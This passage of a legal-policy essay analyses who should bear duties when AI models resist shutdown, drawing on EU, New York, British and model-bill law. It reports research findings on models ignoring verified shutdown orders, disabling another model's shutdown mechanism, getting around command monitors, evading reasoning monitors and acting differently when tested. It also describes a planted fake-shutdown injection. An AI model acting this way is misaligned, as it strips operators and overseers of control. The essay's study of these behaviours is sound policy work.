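The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. Under the July 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and targeted access for testing. A developer that knows its shutdown training tends to wear off under fine-tuning would have to tell the new provider. The original provider has no duty to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn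 its system into a high-risk one, which gives every cautious developer a reason to include this restriction in its terms of use.

The Act counts a modification as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For general-purpose models, as distinct from the systems built on them, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a rough numerical test under which a modifier becomes the model's provider if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. This test is a poor guide to shutdown resistance, because a contractor could weaken a model's acceptance of shutdown with a tiny fraction of that computing power and still not count as its provider.

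Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a product-liability bill for US states published by the Future of Life Institute, treats the developer of a frontier model as its "manufacturer" by default. To escape that status, the developer must prove that someone else changed the model's capabilities, behaviour or risk profile in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this change was the proximate cause of the harm, roughly its direct legal cause. Routine fine-tuning and prompt engineering never count as substantial alterations, and neither does any change that the developer knew, or should have known, the release would make possible.

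Suppose the contractor's fine-tuning made the hospital's model resist shutdown, and patients suffered losses. In the EU, if the system was high-risk and the modification substantial, the contractor would become the provider and the developer would keep only a duty to help. In a state that had enacted the model bill, the developer would very likely remain the manufacturer, because developers expect customers to fine-tune. The EU rule encourages the contractor to retest, while the model bill encourages the developer to produce shutdown training that survives ordinary fine-tuning, which no contractor can do. Both incentives are worth having, so a drafter should bind the modifier as well without releasing the developer.

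The model bill comes close to this through joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole loss from any one of several responsible parties. It covers developers, distributors and deployers whose acts were a proximate cause of the harm done by a defective model. The institute's separate strict-liability bill has an exemption for deployers. Suppose the patients lose $1 million, and a court assigns 60% of the responsibility to the developer, 30% to the contractor and 10% to the hospital. The patients can recover the full amount from the developer. The developer can then reclaim $100,000 from the hospital, but if the contractor is bankrupt, the developer bears the contractor's $300,000 share. A court setting the shares must consider, among other things, each party's access to information about the model's behaviour, which is the test of who can observe.

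New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act binds only developers. The law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the same computing threshold that California's SB 53 uses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the law does not cover companies that only use, license, host or build on other people's models. The hospital and the contractor would therefore have no duties under it.

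The RAISE Act no longer has a rule for models that change owners, but the version that the governor signed in December 2025, which Counsel Stack reproduces, did. An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate gives the same rule in full: if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model and kept none, the recipient became the "large developer" and took on the duties. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, signed on 27 March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, removed the rule. It repealed the whole article and substituted a new one whose definitions depend on who trained the model.

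The change leaves a gap when a developer sells a finished model. The buyer did not train the model, so it is not a frontier developer of that model. The seller must report incidents only for "its" frontier models, and can argue that a model it has sold is no longer one of them. The new text mentions transfers once, where it requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement when ownership of the model changes. A penalty provision in the same section refers to "any person" who operates a large model without a current statement, and New York might try to use it against a buyer, though it is a weak basis for a duty. The product-liability bill avoids the problem by counting anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model as its developer.

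### Whom Article 5 binds

The bans in Article 5 of the AI Act cover three acts but don't specify which roles they apply to. Evans and Nance, lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, argue that the bans therefore bind more than providers. The Act's definition of a provider includes a condition that the provider act under its own name. Article 5 has no such condition, so in their view it covers anyone who makes a banned system available or operational, whatever the branding. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 focus on providers and deployers and don't settle the question.

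The Act's definitions at least partly support Evans and Nance. An importer is a person in the EU who "places on the market" a system bearing the name of someone outside the EU, so an importer by definition performs one of the three banned acts. The 2026 ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent is evidence against their view, since its limits refer to "the deployer" and its recitals to providers, with a narrower rule for deployers. But those limits apply only to the new bans, so they are weak evidence of what the older ones mean.

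Under the guidelines, regulators dividing responsibility between the parties should consider "who in the value chain is best placed" to adopt a preventive measure, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) reports that a provider that learns of prohibited misuse, for example because the system runs on its own platform, should act on it. This approach is close to Calabresi's test combined with the test of who can observe the misuse. But a regulator would apply it after the event, and companies need to know beforehand which of them has to act, particularly when fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

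A shutdown ban copied from Article 5 would leave the same doubt about a cloud company that hosts the hospital's model. The host can cut the power, but it probably doesn't know how the model was trained or what instructions the hospital gave the model. On Evans and Nance's reading, the host might be in breach simply for making the model operational. A drafter can avoid that result by naming those the ban binds. If the host is meant to be bound, the drafter should give it a duty it can perform, such as stopping the server when an authorised person asks.

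### Driving rules when nobody drives

Most road traffic rules bind the driver, but when software drives, there may be no human driver to bind. Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with this by creating new legal roles. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

A vehicle can be authorised as self-driving only if it has an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. This company has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally, and it must be of good repute, competent and financially sound. Parliament thus requires the company to meet the ability-to-pay test before the vehicle carries any passengers.

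The Act then distinguishes two ways of using such a vehicle. In the first, a person called the "user-in-charge" sits at the controls. While the self-driving feature is engaged, they are immune from offences arising from how the vehicle drives, such as jumping a red light. If the vehicle prompts them to take over, they become answerable for the driving after a set period. They also keep duties unrelated to driving, such as having insurance. In the second, nobody needs to be at the controls, and a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey, such as the vehicle stopping in a live lane.

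Under the Act, a self-driving vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence for a human driver. Nobody is convicted, but the regulator can act against the company, including by issuing compliance notices, imposing fines or suspending the authorisation. Civil claims fall under a 2018 Act, which requires the insurer to pay anyone injured by a self-driving vehicle and allows it to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to work out whether the fault lay in the software, the sensors or the maintenance.

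In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but had nobody to cite. Under a state law passed the year before and taking effect in July 2026, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits that driverless companies need. The notice carries no fine, but the department can investigate and restrict or suspend a permit. This resembles the incident report that the previous section proposed for shutdown resistance, except that the police start the process and the company cannot keep the incident from the regulator.

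Several features would transfer well to general-purpose models. A legislature could require a named, solvent company to be responsible for every released model. It could separate the duties of the company that designs the model from those of the operator that monitors it in use, as British law does. It could also make a model's resistance to an authorised shutdown a trigger for investigation, without making that event itself anyone's offence. If lawmakers relieve a user of a duty, they should give that duty to someone else in the same statute, as the British Act does.

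The immunity for users fits AI models less well. A passenger in a driverless taxi chooses little beyond the destination, whereas the hospital can tell its model to let nothing interrupt a data migration. That instruction helps to cause the resistance, so any immunity should exclude people who instructed or configured the model to resist. Authorisation is also harder to apply to models than to cars. Regulators can identify a particular vehicle by its number plate and authorise it for particular roads, but thousands of people can copy a model file, alter it and put it to uses its developer has never heard of. Authorisation works for models that stay on their developer's servers, but for other models it can reach little beyond the original release.

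### Open weights

A developer that releases open weights lets anyone download the trained numbers that make up a model, and afterwards it cannot switch off the copies, correct them, or see what they do. Whoever runs a copy has all the control that matters during operation, so under the cheapest-avoider test they should bear the duties that concern operation. The developer still controls everything before release, when it can test how easily fine-tuning removes the model's acceptance of shutdown and decide not to publish a model that fails.

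The EU AI Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover the practices prohibited by Article 5, according to Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). Under the recitals to the EU's 2026 amendments, however, a provider's corrective measures after release need only be reasonable given how it distributed the system, "such as open-source releases". The New York governor's signing memorandum for the RAISE Act similarly allows a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated third party to describe the limits of its knowledge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

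The product-liability bill is much harsher. It treats a developer that released the weights as a manufacturer, and the developer cannot use the alteration defence for changes that the release foreseeably enabled. Suppose a stranger deliberately removes the model's acceptance of shutdown and publishes the altered version. Any developer could have predicted that someone would try this, so the developer would probably remain the manufacturer. The bill's supporters can argue that the stranger is anonymous and penniless, and that only the developer could have prevented the release. But the rule would make open release of any capable model very hard to insure. A middle course would require the developer to test for foreseeable modifications before release, and would also bind anyone who deliberately removes the shutdown training or knowingly runs a model altered in this way.

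### Use inside the developer's own company

A developer that uses a model for its own work is developer, deployer and user at once. This makes it easy to decide who bears the duty, but a rule may still fail to cover the activity. New York's RAISE Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a ban on deploying models that resist shutdown would not cover one that its developer used only internally, for example to write code. New York handles internal use separately, by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of the catastrophic risk it poses, normally every three months. Their safety frameworks must also cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight during internal use.

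The European Commission's guidelines count "in-house development or deployment" as putting a system into service. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that this is in tension with the AI Act's exemption for research and development. For a shutdown rule, "operate" would be a better verb than "deploy" or "put into service". A drafter could then explicitly exempt controlled tests.

### Several models acting together

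Suppose the hospital's main model delegates a backup to a second model from another developer. The main model then receives a shutdown command and stops. The second model, which has been instructed to complete the backup, detects that the main model has stopped and restarts it. Each model might pass every shutdown test when tested on its own.

Laws that allocate duties along a chain are hard to apply when a product combines several models. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that the AI Act presumes a largely linear chain from model to system to deployer, while companies increasingly combine several models and services in one product. The product-liability bill treats every developer that contributed to a model as its manufacturer, but these developers are jointly liable only if a court finds that model defective, and in a combined product perhaps no single model is. Article 25 of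 the AI Act helps somewhat with high-risk systems, because it requires the provider to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models and tools about the information and technical access it needs.

The company that connected the models is best placed to bear the duty for what they do together, because it chose the combination and only it can test it. In this case that is either the hospital or the contractor, and the statute should place the duty on whoever integrated the models. The statute could separately require each developer to make its model obey stop signals and pass them on, since an integrator cannot easily add that later.

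### A developer that no longer exists

A developer may dissolve while hundreds of hospitals are still using its model. If another company has bought the model, the duty should pass with it, as it would have under New York's repealed transfer rule. A better version would also cover partial transfers. The old rule applied only if the seller kept no rights, so a seller could have avoided it by keeping a trivial licence.

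If a developer shuts down and nobody buys its model, the law needs a fallback. Regulators could require a developer, before release, to name a successor or buy insurance that outlasts it. The deployer should have to stop using the model within a fixed time unless someone else takes over its maintenance. Companies might also dissolve on purpose to avoid liability. The early print of the New York bill directed courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably and the structure would frustrate recovery. The amended law's section on violations has no such provision.

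### Contracts that shift the cost

Whoever the statute binds will try to pass the cost on. A developer can require a hospital that uses its system to indemnify it, meaning the hospital repays whatever the developer has to pay out. Economists tend to see some merit in this, because a contract can correct a legislature's poor choice of whom to bind. If the hospital can fit a cut-off switch more cheaply than the developer can improve the system's training, the hospital can take on the risk in exchange for a lower price.

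The argument assumes that the hospital knows the risk and can bargain over it, but Tsalidis found that developers have almost exclusive access to the test results and training data, and use standard contracts to push liability onto customers with little ability to test the model. The bill therefore voids any term that requires others in the chain to indemnify the developer, though a developer may still indemnify a hospital. A developer could also recover from a careless hospital, but only in proportion to what the hospital contributed to the harm.

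A drafter can leave more room for contracts by separating the duty from the cost of meeting it. The parties could agree who pays for testing, or who repays whom after a civil claim, but the party the law names would still answer to the regulator and could not reclaim a fine. Article 25 could be clearer on this. A company that puts its name on someone else's high-risk system becomes the provider "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations otherwise, so a regulator would have to decide how far it is bound by such an arrangement.

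### Individual officers

A legislature can bind individuals as well as companies, and may want to if it fears that a company will treat fines as a business expense. Tsalidis's bill does this by defining a developer to include anyone who controls the company through "day-to-day managerial authority" over training, evaluation or release. Passive investors and board members without that authority are exempt. A chief executive who personally runs releases could therefore be liable for all of a patient's loss.

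Criminal statutes usually require more. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 makes a director or manager guilty of the company's offence if it happened with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect. American food and drug law goes further. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over a rat-infested warehouse because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation. The Court accepted that an officer who was powerless to do so would have a defence.

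For shutdown resistance, an officer's personal duties should cover decisions the officer makes, such as signing a false test report or keeping a model in service after engineers have reported that it resists. An officer cannot decide what a model will do in a situation nobody tested, and a law that threatened prison for that behavior would mostly lead competent people to leave the signing to someone else.

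## Finding out what the developer could foresee and control

A developer makes hundreds of decisions in building a model, and none of them is to make it resist shutdown. If the model does resist, the developer may still be responsible, much as a company that pays couriers by the delivery may be responsible for how fast they ride. How much responsibility is fair, and whether imposing it will do any good, depends on what the developer could have known when it made those decisions and what it could have done differently.

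### What people decide

The developer's staff choose the training data, the rewards and the tests, and decide whether to release the model. The data include the text from which the model first learns to predict language. The rewards are used later, in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model in September, covers decisions at every stage of the model's development. OpenAI credits improvements in the model's behaviour to changes ranging from the mix of training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. The training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. The model had to pass behavioural tests and go through a period of restricted use before employees could use it widely for coding.

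Choices like these can unintentionally produce shutdown resistance. If graders reward finished tasks, a model that stops halfway scores poorly. Training may then strengthen a habit of carrying on, which may persist even when somebody wants the model to stop. This explanation is plausible, but one can rarely trace a particular refusal to a particular reward.

Under a strict standard, the developer's ignorance is no excuse, so what it could foresee and control matters mainly for judging whether the rule is sensible. Under a fault-based standard, these facts largely decide the case. Under a best-efforts standard, they are needed to determine which measures to require, since there is little point in requiring one that doesn't work.

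### The maths-problem experiments

The best-known measurements of shutdown resistance come from *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), which reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, it was told that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and went on to answer later problems.

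According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosophical critique, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction about it. When the user's message told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the message made clear that shutdown came first even if it interrupted the task, and in 2% when the message said that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

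Schlatter and colleagues found that some models resisted shutdown in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly instructed to allow it. Models were consistently less likely to obey this instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company writes when it sets up a model, than in the user's message. This is awkward for deployers, because a hospital or its contractor would naturally put a shutdown rule in the system prompt.

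Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, ran a follow-up in 2025. Thorstad reports that they eliminated the resistance in three leading models by strengthening the instruction and telling the models how to comply. The models still did not resist when told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which is when a drive to survive should appear. These results suggest that unclear instructions caused the resistance. The title of Schlatter and colleagues' paper attributes it to unfinished tasks, so the two teams disagree less than one might expect.

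Thorstad disputes the claim that future systems would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad objects to using the maths experiments to support that claim because the task involved no significant harm, this is one study of one task, most of the trouble came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions help. These are good objections to that claim, although the point about Grok 4 holds only where the prompt included an instruction. Without one, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in most trials. A drafter needs only the weaker claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, which Thorstad doesn't expect anyone to contest.

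A drafter also doesn't need to know whether a model "wants" to survive. If the hospital's model keeps running because its instructions were ambiguous, it has still failed to stop. The follow-up matters more for deciding who could have prevented the incident. The person who wrote the instructions, who often works for the deployer, could have written better ones. But a developer can predict that some customers will write unclear prompts, and it can give them tested wording or train the model to prioritize shutdown by default.

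### Protecting another model

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes how researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect other models. The researchers gave seven models office tasks at a fictional AI company, in which doing the job properly would lead to another model's shutdown. Nobody told the models to prevent the shutdown, but all seven did so at significant rates. When the other model was one it had worked well with, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

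Gemini 3 Pro also protected itself more often when another model was present, disabling its own shutdown mechanism 31% of the time, compared with 1% when it was alone. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team does not know why any of this happens. Possible explanations include role-playing and an overgeneralised idea of harm.

Song also said that the prompts did not stress the importance of finishing the task. The prompts in the experiments that Google DeepMind criticised in March 2026 did, and DeepMind found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared once researchers removed such language. But the study's scenarios were fictional and designed to create this conflict, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it would happen in a hospital.

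Even so, the study shows a gap in the earlier drafts. A ban on a system preventing "its shutdown" would not cover the hospital's main model if that model prevented the backup model from being shut down. The drafter should write "its own shutdown or that of another AI system".

### Tests on newer models

Most of the models in those experiments have since been replaced, and later studies have used more realistic tasks. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that company policy usually forbade. In one task, an agent had to preserve a training run that a cost-control system was about to end. It could save the work and request an extension, or interfere with the controls.

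The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those cases. Several of the shortcuts concerned things other than resisting shutdown, such as spending another team's budget, so 5.1% is not a rate of shutdown resistance. When the official route was blocked, the rate was 15.7 percentage points higher than in the matched baseline, but telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues think ambiguous instructions confounded the earlier maths results, and they wrote their tasks to avoid this problem.

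In October, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) published *ShutdownMod*, a broader test of shutdown itself. They inserted shutdown requests into records of agents doing software work and recorded what the model did next. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in 150 tasks, for a total of 63,000 trials. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which would prove that the request came from the authorised operator.

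Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one benchmark, 3.6% on a second called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. In a smaller set of trials, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check. They also tried planting a fake shutdown request in a file that the model would read, in which case stopping was the mistake. These are the Terminal-Bench results:

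| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check available | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

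Without a check, a model that stops readily for its operator will often stop for an impostor too. Anthropic's Fable 5 almost never obeyed a fake request, but it ignored 23% of the real ones. The earlier drafts refer to an "authorised person", so the model needs a way to verify that an order came from one. Whoever builds the software around the model will probably have to provide it, and the rule should allow a few seconds for the check.

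In the developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 postponed one verified shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". After receiving a warning that its budget was nearly used up and an order to stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

Most failures were less explicit than these. In 77% of the failures without a signature check, the model neither refused nor asked for more time, but carried on working. It is debatable whether such a model "acts to prevent or delay" its shutdown, the phrase used in several of the earlier drafts. A rule that also requires the model to halt within a stated time avoids this question. Whatever the wording, a regulator should judge the model's conduct, not its tone. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*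 (2026), for example, tests fine-tuned models for shutdown resistance. Under one of its grading guides, a real attempt to avoid shutdown counts as resistance even if the model is polite, but a sentimental remark about being switched off does not.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra also reports how often models try to get around obstacles. In one test, a second model that reviews risky commands has just blocked a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. When the obstacle was instead something like an access-denied error, Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI warns that a test without failures does not establish that a model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

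The wording of its instructions still affects how Astra behaves. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave it difficult hacking exercises in a simulation. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled this out more explicitly.

### How far to trust the rates

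Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A regulator therefore can't correct for the effect by adding a fixed margin to the measured rate.

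Building tests from real work should help make them harder to distinguish from genuine use. Biyani and colleagues asked other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The models' average estimate was 0.79 for the developers' sessions, 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use, and at least 0.95 for the two benchmarks.

The method has other limits. It measures only what a model does after a request arrives, so a model that persuaded its operator not to send one would get a perfect score. It covers only software work, and only goals stated in the model's instructions. The results also date quickly, which matters because a legal test has to apply to the version customers will use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared in November, only a month after ShutdownMod reported on Fable 5.

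### "The model resists" is a statement about frequency

All seven models in ShutdownMod failed to comply with at least one request, but none failed to comply with most of them. A useful answer to whether a model "resists shutdown" therefore includes a rate and the test conditions.

Test conditions can matter more than the choice of model. On the same benchmark, Fable 5 failed 0% or 23% of shutdown tests, depending on whether it could check a signature, so it could pass or fail a rule that allowed failures in up to 1% of tests. Qwen failed to comply with 6.1% of requests in the developers' sessions, but with 18.2% of those that simply told it to stop. A developer that chose its own mix of requests could therefore lower its average failure rate a good deal without changing the model. The law, or a regulator acting under it, should specify the wording of the orders, the kind of work they interrupt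 and the means of verification. It should probably set a limit for each kind of order as well as for the average.

A single incident is also harder to interpret when a model misbehaves only some of the time. If a model resists one in 1,000 shutdowns, an incident at the hospital could happen after either careful or careless training. The developer's test records would be far better evidence of which it was.

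### General and particular foreseeability

By December 2026 no developer could plausibly claim that it had never thought of shutdown resistance. Biyani and colleagues cite theoretical arguments for expecting it from as early as 2008, researchers have published measurements on dozens of models, and Microsoft's draft code forbids it by name. The claim would have been more believable for a model released in 2022, before any of these experiments, so a court or regulator should ask what was known when the model was released.

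Developers' own documents help establish that date. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. A developer that publishes a statement like this can hardly claim later that it did not know of the general risk.

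The particular instance is much harder to foresee. On the first of the two ShutdownMod benchmarks, DeepSeek's failure rate rose from 1.6% for requests early in a task to 6.1% for late ones, while on the second, Qwen's fell from 21.6% to 2.9%. Overall, Qwen failed in 0.9% of trials on the first benchmark and 11.7% on the second. A developer that had run only the first would have had little reason to expect the higher rate, and even less reason to expect that a model would hold out for ten minutes during one hospital's server maintenance.

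Between these extremes, a developer can foresee which circumstances raise the risk. Published tests suggest several: unclear instructions, a job that is almost finished, a blocked official route, an order the model can't verify, and the presence of another model. If the hospital's model resisted near the end of a data migration after an unsigned order, the developer could have predicted that incidents would happen in conditions like those, though not that particular one. Which of these descriptions a court should use is a legal question for the fault-based standard, and the answer could affect whether the developer is liable.

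What a developer can foresee also depends on how much it tests. A developer that runs 50,000 shutdown tests will learn of weaknesses that a competitor that tests less never discovers, and in a lawsuit its own records will show what it knew. As with the reporting duty, a rule that considers only what a developer knew discourages testing, so the rule should also require it.

### Preventing, detecting and limiting

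Foresight matters only if the developer could have acted on it. "Control" can mean preventing the conduct, detecting it, or limiting what the model can do while it resists. A developer may be much better at one of these than at another.

Preventing the conduct is the most desirable form of control, but it is also the least complete. Developers do it through training, and the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra suggests that training can substantially reduce related behaviour within one model generation. Deployers can help by giving the system clear instructions and a way to verify orders. But nobody can yet prevent shutdown resistance completely, and developers have the least influence over copies of their models that others have fine-tuned.

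The hospital can easily detect a model that carries on working by checking whether it is still running 30 seconds after the order, which requires no insight into the model. It is very hard to notice that a model is discouraging its operator from ordering a shutdown, or has falsely reported that another model has stopped. To detect such conduct, developers rely partly on reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, but it found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's did, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to try. The UK AI Security Institute reported a similar trend across frontier models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

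A statute should not require developers to monitor a model by reading its reasoning, since that method may stop working. It could instead require them to show what share of planted incidents their monitoring catches. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, an earlier study, treats monitoring during use and investigation after an incident as separate parts of oversight. That is a reason to require logs as well, stored where the model can't change them.

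Limiting the conduct means arranging things so that resistance achieves little, for example through the hospital's separate off switch, proposed earlier, or tighter permissions. If the model ignores an order, someone uses the switch, and the hospital loses perhaps a minute. The model resists as often as before but does less harm. For use inside the company, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly lists monitoring after the fact separately from "blocking interventions" such as sandboxes, which confine a model to a restricted environment.

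Limits are very useful to a drafter because they work even when nobody has foreseen the particular instance. A hospital doesn't need to know why or when a model might ignore an order before fitting a switch that the model can't reach. But an agent with few permissions is less useful, an abrupt cut-off may leave a database half-copied, and the model can still do damage within the permissions it has. The developer can impose limits directly only while it runs the model on its own servers.

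A developer that says it could not control what happened at the hospital may be right that it could not have prevented the incident. A regulator should then ask whether the developer's monitoring could have caught the resistance within a minute, and whether the developer told the hospital to keep the off switch out of the model's reach.

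## Applying a strict standard

Under a strict standard, a developer loses even if it proves it could not have prevented the hospital incident. But lawyers use "strict" for two different rules, and a drafter who confuses them may write a law that never forbids shutdown resistance.

### Paying for harm and breaking a rule

Under strict liability for harm, the person who caused a loss must compensate others for it, however careful that person was. If a company blasts rock and debris goes through a neighbour's roof, the company must pay for the roof even if it followed every safety procedure.

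The other rule, strict breach, puts a person in breach whenever the forbidden thing happens, whether or not it hurts anyone. Speeding laws sometimes work this way. In a 1976 case that the Supreme Court of Canada recounted in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), Ontario's appeal court restored a speeding conviction even though a police test had shown the driver's speedometer was faulty.

Strict liability for harm requires payment for harm but prohibits nothing. The company can keep blasting as long as it pays for the damage. If the hospital's model resists shutdown for ten minutes and nobody suffers a loss, the developer owes nothing and can leave the model as it is. If the delay injures a patient, the developer owes only what it would owe if the model had caused the same injury while obeying every order.

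Under strict breach, the ten-minute holdout is enough for a regulator to act. But if the fine is small and fixed, the developer can again treat it as the price of breaking the rule. Suppose 5,000 hospitals each give ten shutdown orders a year and the model resists one order in 10,000. The developer will breach the rule about five times a year. At $100,000 per breach, it pays about $500,000, less than the $600,000 that better training cost in the earlier example, so it may decide to keep paying. A legislature that wants a real prohibition should also let the regulator order retraining or withdrawal, or make the fines rise steeply with each repeated breach.

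### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for US states that the institute published in July 2026. It imposes strict liability for harm. The bill declares the development, training and release of a frontier model to be an "abnormally dangerous activity", the common-law category that includes blasting. A frontier developer is then liable for all catastrophic harm that the model causes, "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". Harm is catastrophic if it involves any of the following:

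- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. For example, if a developer's models cause one death at each of 100 hospitals in a year, the bill covers all of them, but the first victim's family can't know that it has a claim until 99 more people have died, and until then it has to rely on ordinary law.

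The infrastructure threshold is qualitative and covers any asset whose disruption would have a "debilitating impact" on the state's public health or safety. A ten-minute holdout at one hospital would almost certainly fall short, though a failure that disabled a whole region's hospitals might qualify.

Every frontier developer that contributed to the model is jointly and severally liable. This can include the developer of the base model, a company that did material fine-tuning, and one that released the weights. Whoever pays can recover shares from the others based on how much each contributed to the harm. But this liability covers only frontier developers, meaning companies that have carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations and control a frontier model, together with those who manage them. The contractor whose fine-tuning made the hospital's model resist would therefore owe nothing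 under the bill. The hospital is also exempt, as are distributors, cloud hosts and end users, provided they are independent of the developer. Other laws, such as negligence, still apply to them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, defends the exemption partly by arguing that smaller companies can do little to test or fix the underlying model. That is a good reason to exempt a clinic, but not a contractor that undid the developer's shutdown training, because the contractor could have repeated the tests.

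California's AB 316 bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously but preserves evidence about foreseeability. The ARCH Act closes this gap by also barring a developer from pleading that its model acted "unexpectedly or contrary to its design". Foreseeability still matters for a developer that releases weights, which is liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years. That developer could argue that this narrower rule replaces the general one, in which case open release would reduce its liability. The institute presumably didn't intend this, and a legislature that adopts the bill should specify which rule prevails.

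Victims can sue individually or as a class within six years of when they discovered the injury or should have. The state's attorney general can seek court orders and civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, though that cap does not apply when the harm is to critical infrastructure. But the strict liability section only establishes when a developer must pay, so it contains nothing a developer could violate. A court would probably treat causing catastrophic harm as the violation, but a drafter who wants penalties would do better to state a forbidden act. The deployer exemption and the open-weights rule also refer to a "high-capability AI model", which the bill never defines. Anyone adapting the bill should replace that term with "frontier AI model".

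Members of Congress are also considering liability. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue companies that develop AI. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models.

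### Defective products in the EU

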